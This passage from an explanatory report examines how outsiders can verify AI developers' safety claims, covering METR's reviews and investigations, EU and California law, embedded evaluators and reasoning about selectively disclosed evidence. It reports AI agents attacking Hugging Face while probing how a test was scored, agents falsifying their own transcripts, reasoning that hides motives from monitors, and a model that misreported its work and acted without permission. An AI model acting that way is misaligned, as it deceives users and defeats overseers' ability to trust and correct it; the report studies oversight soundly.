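When the paper came out, its contributors considered only level 1 achievable, and auditors had already run early pilots. They thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting intellectual property and standardising their methods. They said level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

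The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At level 2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. So a level 2 audit of OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra could confirm that the company ran the alignment tests and got the bad results it described, but could not rule out an elaborate deception.

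Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies. The levels would be hard to apply to the export-control order against Anthropic, because the National Security Agency may have held the most important evidence and no private auditor will get years of unrestricted access to that agency.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Two reviews by METR show how much a reviewer can do with complete documents but few raw records. METR reviewed reports in which Anthropic argued that its models pose very little *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was defending its decision to keep the models in use, so it had a commercial interest in METR's agreement.

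The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, evidence it had used to rate the model's autonomy, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. METR then asked for more information by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

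Anthropic was too confident in one of its answers, which said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep its motives out of the text that its monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered this by reading the report more carefully, because the report was written before Anthropic looked again.

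METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, based partly on figures it took on trust.

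Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which METR did by asking four questions:

- How extensive are the redactions?
- Are the publicly stated reasons for them correct?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Does any hidden passage bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment covered how the models differed from each other and from an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public version saying it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen the estimate, although the figure is still not public.

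The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and took about a month. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels appropriate on the whole, although one of the passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. None of the five passages affected its conclusions much.

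These checks cover only what Anthropic wrote in the report and then removed. Anthropic also told METR things privately that never appeared in any version, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. In several places, METR dropped or softened a criticism because of a private explanation. METR marks these places, so readers can see that the explanation satisfied METR, but they often cannot judge the explanation themselves. METR (2026) also published its review of the February draft, which lets readers see which objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised its text.

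Some of METR's best criticisms did not depend on secret material. Anthropic's claim that the model had limited research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's published system card, five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

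METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about the supporting claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A withheld model has no record of public use, so the same access would support a weaker conclusion about GPT-6.1 Astra.

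### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR had much better access to raw records when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but less control over the questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this access and the limits on its control. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote it.

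They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resembled questions that METR had previously proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

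| Question about the evidence | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the investigators see? | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged |
| Whom did they interview? | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Who selected the transcripts? | OpenAI, first by searching for signs of the intrusion, later by a broader search for agents that had used the main message board |
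| What could they not use? | The main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too, and OpenAI's infrastructure, although they could request data from it |

METR's investigators first visited OpenAI for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and METR substantially revised its report both times. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts until the third visit. To test whether the larger collection they then received was complete, they drew a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant message-board activity. This test is a much stronger basis for judging completeness than the company's assurance that it had handed over everything, though it covers only one message board and a few days.

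Three people could not read so much material, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. METR says these agents made errors that it did not catch for some time. The records were also flawed because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of cases. METR found only small-scale tests of this falsification but could not rule out subtler forms.

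METR concluded that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how an automated test was being scored. METR's level of access makes these findings about what happened well supported, but they don't show whether OpenAI could safely resume similar training. That depends on the causes and remedies, which the investigation did not cover. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover root causes too, and acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

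### What the law can force a developer to hand over

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their files by agreement, whereas the EU AI Act lets the European Commission compel access. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation prescribed by the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission has to state its purpose and set a deadline. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk to the EU as a whole, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

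Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine providers that refuse access or supply misleading information up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests that month.

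A provider that fully answers a request for documents under Article 91 gives the Commission complete documents and answers to questions, which is roughly what METR had for its reviews of Anthropic. The Commission can then judge whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but to check the company's test results it would need to evaluate the model under Article 92. It is less clear how far these powers apply to a model that a company has never put on the European market, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

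Under SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, developers may redact parts of the documents they must publish, but only to the extent necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator or a court can therefore later compare the description with the hidden passage. Until that happens, there may be no outside check on the description, and METR's quibbles over Anthropic's descriptions of its redactions suggest that even a cooperative company can get one slightly wrong.

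The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Officials can draw only weak conclusions from a summary, but it may help them decide what to ask about. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A company that invented a catastrophic danger to explain a cancelled launch could therefore be breaking the law and face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

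Both laws apply to developers and do not give access to a government's files. A European official with every power in Articles 91 to 93 could have obtained Anthropic's test results for Fable 5, but not the intelligence that the US government may have relied on.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, leading developers promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's while a model is still in training and testing, which in one respect goes further than these laws. Apollo Research, which has a professional interest in such work, argues for it in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring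 and procedures as on the model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, and warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence on decisions.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but excluding the architecture is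 more of a problem. METR's 2025 checklist included a question about how much hidden computation a model performs between the words it produces, and an evaluator who cannot see the architecture would have to take the answer on trust.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and deeper access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A reader told that "independent evaluators" have approved a claim should therefore ask which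 tier they were in.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed a month later. The terms that Mowshowitz reproduces vary widely. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it, which is an improvement on the fixed list of questions in August. METR will also be able to query versions of the model from different stages of training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks much like contract work.

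Under an unusual restriction, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken or malicious remarks, but also makes interviews less useful for the matters they reveal best. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records it, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

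METR's team at Anthropic probably sees more of the company's daily work than the Commission does, and sees it sooner. But the Commission has the advantage when the company doesn't want to cooperate, because a provider that refuses its requests risks a fine. A developer can presumably end a voluntary arrangement like METR's, or narrow its scope for the next assessment.

### Who appoints the reviewer, who pays and who can veto publication

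Deep access is less useful if the reviewer has reason to please the company. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about independence. A developer could pick lenient evaluators without asking them to change their findings. Article 92 avoids this because the Commission appoints the experts. For private audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest other remedies, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

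Payment arrangements vary more. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and says that they should not own shares in the company. Because of Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic, a favourable report from it would be weaker evidence than the same report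 from METR, even if Accenture does careful work.

AI companies' right to veto publication has narrowed over the past year, at least for METR's reviews. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed a veto. In the end, METR only reworded one minor point. At OpenAI in August, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had over a hundred. METR stated at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

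Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

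A reviewer can hold back criticism even when the developer has no formal veto over its report. METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and its staff knew that a harsh report on the Hugging Face incident might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next one. The report acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. A regulator that can compel access has less reason to worry about whether companies will invite it back.

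## Drawing conclusions from evidence that the other side selected

Even a reviewer with good access usually reads only part of the evidence, and the party that holds the evidence often chooses which part. For example, OpenAI chose the transcripts that METR's investigators first saw after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if every chosen document is genuine, the reviewer still has to ask how easily that party could have found similar documents if its case were bad.

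### Why a chosen exhibit proves less

Suppose a government restricts a model, and a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the government's case is sound. The evidence is a set of exhibits, such as test reports, and each is either strong or weak. If the case is sound, each exhibit has a 90% chance of being strong. If the case is unsound, the chance is still 30%, because even a bad case usually has a few strong exhibits.

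The judge draws one exhibit at random and finds it strong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the case is sound is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

Now suppose the government has five independent exhibits and shows the judge the best one. A government with a sound case will almost certainly have at least one strong exhibit (1 − 0.1⁵, or 0.99999), but a government with an unsound case will have one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The judge's belief that the case is sound should rise only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.83), or about 55%. Even if the document is the same as before, it is weaker evidence because a government with an unsound case could probably have produced one like it. If the government had twenty exhibits, the judge's belief should barely move from 50%.

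The judge can undo much of this by asking for more exhibits. The table shows the judge's belief after reading one or more exhibits that are all strong.

| Exhibits read, all strong | The judge drew them at random | The government picked them from five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 90% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 86% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) studied a similar situation, in which a salesman knows many facts about a product and the buyer has time for only a few. He showed that the salesman can be expected to report the most favourable facts, so a sensible buyer assumes that the facts left out are no better than the worst one reported. By the same reasoning, a judge who asks for the government's best exhibit and gets a weak one can infer that the other exhibits are no stronger. With the numbers above, the chance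 that the case is sound falls below 0.01%.

These calculations depend on how many exhibits the holder had to choose from and whether those exhibits are independent. The holder may not volunteer either fact. Independence matters because five reports on the same flawed test will probably all look strong together, so reading all five is little better than reading one.

### Random and chosen samples of logs

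The same problem arises when an auditor reads logs. Suppose a developer wants to lift a restriction and says its model hardly ever breaks a certain safety rule. The auditor draws 300 logs at random and finds no violations. If the model broke the rule in 1% of all logs, a random sample of 300 would contain no violations only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

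A clean sample of 300 logs may not be reassuring enough. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, a sample that size would contain a violation only about 26% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), so the auditor would probably find none. At that rate, a system that produces a million logs a day would have a thousand violations daily. To bring the upper bound on the violation rate down to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean logs.

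If the developer chooses the 300 logs, the auditor can't put any useful bound on how often the model broke the rule. A developer whose model broke the rule in half of its one million logs could still hand over 300 clean ones, so the auditor learns only that at least 300 clean logs exist.

Logs selected by a developer are better evidence that something happened than of how often it happened. If a developer withholds a model and hands over ten logs in which it deceived users, the auditor can confirm the ten deceptions, provided the logs are genuine. But the auditor cannot tell whether the ten came from a hundred logs or ten million, and the case for withholding the model may well depend on that.

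Random sampling can go wrong too. The auditor has to draw from a complete list of logs, which the developer should finalise before it learns which logs the auditor wants. METR's test for missing transcripts at OpenAI is one way to check that the list is complete. The auditor also has to recognise violations. An auditor who spots only half the violations can claim a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

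A random sample may also contain very few of the logs that matter most. If the dangerous behaviour occurs only in a kind of task that makes up 1% of the logs, a sample of 300 will include about three such tasks. The auditor can draw a separate random sample from those tasks to get more of them. The auditor can concentrate on suspicious areas as long as the developer doesn't pick the logs within them.

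### When silence is bad news

A holder may also show nothing at all. One argument from economics is that a reviewer should then assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller whose box could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or be vague, but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six.

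Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* uses students' grades to show why silence suggests bad news. Suppose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal them. An employer will then expect a silent student to have about 2.9, the average of the rest. Students with more than 2.9 now do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain by revealing it.

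The argument needs five premises:

- The holder cannot lie, because others can check whatever it says at no cost.
- The holder has the evidence, and the reviewer knows this.
- Disclosure costs the holder nothing.
- The holder wants the reviewer to think as well of its case as possible, and the reviewer knows this too.
- The reviewer draws the right conclusion from silence, and the holder expects that.

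Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several facts to report, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He acknowledged his model's strong assumption that the buyer can in effect verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Reviewers of AI restrictions can rarely verify both.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information that would not harm their companies' earnings if disclosed. In the paper's model, as Smith presents it, the second premise is false because a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, which lets managers with bad news withhold it.

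Suppose instead that half the students in the grades example never received a grade and cannot prove it. The employer should no longer assume the worst about a silent student, who may be an ordinary student without a grade. The process stops when students below about 2.83 keep quiet and the employer expects about 2.83 from anyone who is silent. If only one student in ten lacks a grade, the figure drops to about 2.48. Silence still lowers the employer's estimate below the overall average of 3.0, but by much less than in Grossman's argument.

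The same difficulty arises with witnesses. A listener who doesn't know how much a witness knows cannot tell whether the witness is hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives were still unclear about ten years later.

A reviewer should find out whether evidence exists before drawing conclusions from a failure to disclose it. This is often easier than getting the evidence. A developer can list the tests it ran without giving the results, and an agency can confirm that it wrote an assessment, and when, without revealing its sources. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the company has received information. A reviewer who has obtained a list of a developer's tests can similarly expect the developer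 to withhold fewer results.

The third premise also fails for many AI restrictions, because disclosure may be burdensome or illegal. Suppose again that every student has a grade, but revealing it is as bad for the student as losing 0.3 grade points. Students with grades below 2.6 will then stay silent, and an employer should expect their grades to average about 2.3. If the law forbids all students to reveal their grades, the employer learns nothing from silence and should guess the overall average of 3.0.

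Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without giving the facts behind them. Grossman's argument would have implied that he had no good facts, which would have been too harsh, because outsiders did not know what intelligence he had and publishing it might have exposed a source. But the need for secrecy rarely covers everything a reviewer would like to know. Lutnick could probably have said whether officials had completed a written evaluation before the order without putting any source at risk, so his silence on that point is more suspicious than his silence about the intelligence. Secrecy is also a weaker excuse if the government declassifies findings when they help its case, or if it refuses to show them even to a judge with the authority to read them. Whether a court may formally count silence against the party withholding evidence is a separate legal question.

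### If the reviewer can check only one claim

Reviewers often have time to check just one claim thoroughly. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) works out how to use that single check. One of its examples is an employer who can interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers. The applicant knows how both jobs went and wants to be hired however they went.

Suppose the applicant did either well or badly in each of two previous jobs, all four combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants only people who did well in both. If applicants choose which previous employer to call, anyone with at least one good job will pass, so the employer makes the wrong decision in two of the four cases. The employer does better by asking applicants about both jobs and then tossing a coin to decide whom to call. Someone who did badly in one job and lies about it will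 pass only half the time, so the employer makes the wrong decision in one case out of four on average.

No rule can beat this. An applicant who did badly in one job can repeat whatever an applicant with two good jobs would say. The interview can expose a failure in the first job or in the second, but not both. Glazer and Rubinstein call the general result the L-principle. For the applicant with two good jobs and the two with one good job each, the probabilities of a mistake must add up to at least one. (Rejecting everyone also produces one mistake in four, but the person it wrongs is always the best applicant.)

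The answer changes if doing well in one job can make up for doing badly in the other. Suppose each job has a score from 1 to 5 and the employer wants a total of at least 7. The best rule is then to ask the applicant to name a job with a score of 5 and to check that score. This rule gives the wrong result for 5 of the 25 possible pairs of scores, rejecting people with 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and accepting people with 1 and 5 or 5 and 1. Asking for both scores and checking one at random would be worse, with seven mistakes on average, because almost any weak applicant could exaggerate one score and would be caught only half the time.

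Whether the reviewer or the party holding the evidence should choose what to examine depends on what that party has to prove. If one good example is enough, the party should choose, because it knows where to find one. A government that says users can bypass a model's safeguards needs only one real bypass, so a reviewer with little time should let officials pick their best example. But a developer that says its safeguards hold against every kind of attack cannot prove that with one example. The reviewer should ask the developer to commit to a claim about each kind of attack, and then choose which one to test.

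This also applies to a government's justification as a whole. An order like Lutnick's rests on several claims. If officials could choose which one a reviewer checked, they would presumably choose the existence of the bypass, which nobody disputes. The reviewer would learn more by checking the comparison with other models.

Sometimes both sides should help choose which evidence is checked. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the listener should accept if at least two of three items are good. Under the best rule, the speaker names two items and the listener checks one of them at random. This rule gives the wrong result in 3 cases out of 16, while any rule without randomness does so in at least 4. A reviewer could use this rule if a developer's safety case required any two of its three safeguards to work.

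The model is simpler than a real audit, since each check settles the matter and the holder cannot change the facts. In practice, a developer that knows which safeguard the reviewer will test can improve that one and neglect the others. This is another reason for the reviewer to keep the choice open until the last moment.

### Is a costly decision credible because it is costly?

In Grossman's argument, holders of evidence reveal bad news only because silence would make them look worse. Smith notes that real companies publish bad news more often than models like Grossman's predict. These companies may want a reputation for candour, or they may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. People also tend to believe statements that harm the speaker, which is partly why courts sometimes accept such statements second-hand.

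OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it confirmed on 28 September 2026, is a good test of this instinct. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal details of the deception and overreach that OpenAI cited as its reason. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

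Jain also reported that the model wrote better and was less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping short when a task gets hard. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to keep working when it meets obstacles. This makes her account more plausible, because training a model to be more persistent could easily make it worse at stopping to ask.

A costly decision makes the stated reason credible only if a company without that reason would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the test results were bad, and that OpenAI would shelve a model with bad results 60% of the time. If it would shelve a model with good results only 5% of the time, the decision should raise the outsider's estimate that the results were bad to 92%. But if other motives would lead it to shelve a good model 30% of the time, the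 estimate should rise only to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why other motives matter as much as the cost.

Shelving the model was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The announcement came one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models and where it competes with Anthropic for programmers. But OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun rolling out on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). It had also added two more GPT-6 models the week before the announcement and said that others would follow soon (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* (Digital Trends) reports that OpenAI hopes to reuse the shelved model's base for later versions. So OpenAI gave up, or perhaps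 only postponed, an upgrade to a product that was less than four weeks old.

Several other explanations fit the published facts.

| Possible reason | Facts in its favour | Would it make sense if the test results were good? |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed safety tests (OpenAI's stated reason) | Jain's specific account; outside findings about GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Fear of legal liability | Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June | Hardly, since the legal risk comes mainly from releasing a model after bad results |
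| Improving OpenAI's reputation with politicians | A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week | Yes |
| Weak commercial case | GPT-6 Astra was new and other models were on the way | Yes |
| Not enough time to finish the work | OpenAI had just paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Yes |

Fear of liability is a self-interested motive, but it supports OpenAI's account of the tests, because a company that worries about having to explain bad results in court presumably has them.

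The political explanation is harder to assess. When OpenAI announced the decision, its spokesperson said that safe development starts with what companies like OpenAI do themselves, and called for industry-wide policies. Shelving a model conveniently supported that argument. But OpenAI also told the public that its newest model deceives users, which was unlikely to reassure senators who were about to hold a hearing on badly behaved agents.

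The commercial explanation has less support, because the model was apparently better than its predecessor at demanding tasks. The model could still have been too expensive to run, or too small an improvement to justify a launch. The September pause might also have delayed the work, though this is only a guess from the timing. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that the incident behind the pause involved a different model, but a general pause could have held up GPT-6.1 Astra as well.

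OpenAI's account of the tests is probably true. It is specific, it embarrasses the company, and it would be risky to invent, since the employees who ran the tests could contradict it. It is less certain that the results were bad enough to have made OpenAI shelve the release without its other motives. Jain put the problem fairly mildly, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

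### What outsiders could verify about GPT-6.1 Astra

Outsiders can confirm when OpenAI made the announcement and what else was happening that week. Anyone with access to the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, can test how honest it is, and the UK's AI Security Institute has already published findings about that model. None of this shows how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. The number of news reports doesn't help much either, because most trace back to Jain's interview and OpenAI's confirmation.

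Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. This is the same problem as the chosen exhibit, except that the developer would be choosing its worst results. If OpenAI ran forty evaluations on two equally safe models, the newer one would probably score slightly worse on about half of them by chance. Two bad results are therefore weak evidence unless the oversight body also knows how many evaluations were run and how large the drops were.

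An auditor inside the company could get these figures from the complete list of evaluations. The auditor should also ask when OpenAI set the threshold that the model failed to meet. Jain's explanation would be much stronger if OpenAI had written the threshold down before the tests and GPT-6 Astra had met it. A threshold that OpenAI set or raised after seeing the results could serve any of the motives in the table. With access to both models, the auditor could give them the same tasks and compare each model's reports with the logs of its actions.

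The auditor should also check whether OpenAI's staff still use the model. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants the models it uses internally to be safe, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for those it releases to users. This policy is reasonable because employees may be better placed to catch a model that misreports its work. But if hundreds of engineers still rely on GPT-6.1 Astra every day, OpenAI gave up less than the announcement suggested, and it may consider the model less dangerous than readers of the headlines would assume.

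## Verifying a claim without disclosing the evidence

An auditor who reads secret files can form a view of them, but the public then has to trust the auditor, and some evidence is too sensitive to show even to an auditor. Four methods let a holder support a claim while keeping some or all of the evidence secret:

- a trusted tester repeats the holder's work and publishes only the results;
- the holder publishes a code that fixes the contents of a document, and releases the document later;
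- both sides run a test inside a sealed computer that outputs only the result;
- the holder gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

Developers and evaluators use trusted testers and published codes to support claims about AI, but sealed computers and zero-knowledge proofs are still mostly proposals in this field.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

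On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers got a similar tool. In its system card, a safety report on the model, Anthropic gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for withholding it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, reproduces the passage.

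Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in every major operating system and web browser. They also tested it against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's other defences. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

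Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe only a few. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. A reviewer would want to know whether the flaws were real, whether public models could find them too, and whether a general release would have helped attackers more than defenders.

### Replication by a trusted tester

In an independent replication, the holder gives a tester access to the system. The tester runs its own tests, preferably on other systems too, and publishes the results and conditions but not the tasks. If the tester is honest and competent, readers learn how that version of the system performed under those conditions. They still have to trust the tester, but it may have much less reason than the holder to exaggerate.

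The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished the simulation, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

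AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of industrial equipment.

In May, AISI repeated the tests on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 finished the company network in 3 of 10, the same as the original Mythos Preview. These scores are imprecise because there were so few attempts, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

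AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the model's abilities as invented, especially since AISI has no product to sell. They are weaker support for withholding the model, because a public model did about as well on the same simulated network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics emphasised GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. But Anthropic's most alarming claim was about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software, and breaking into a simulated network mostly tests other skills.

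### The sceptics' tests

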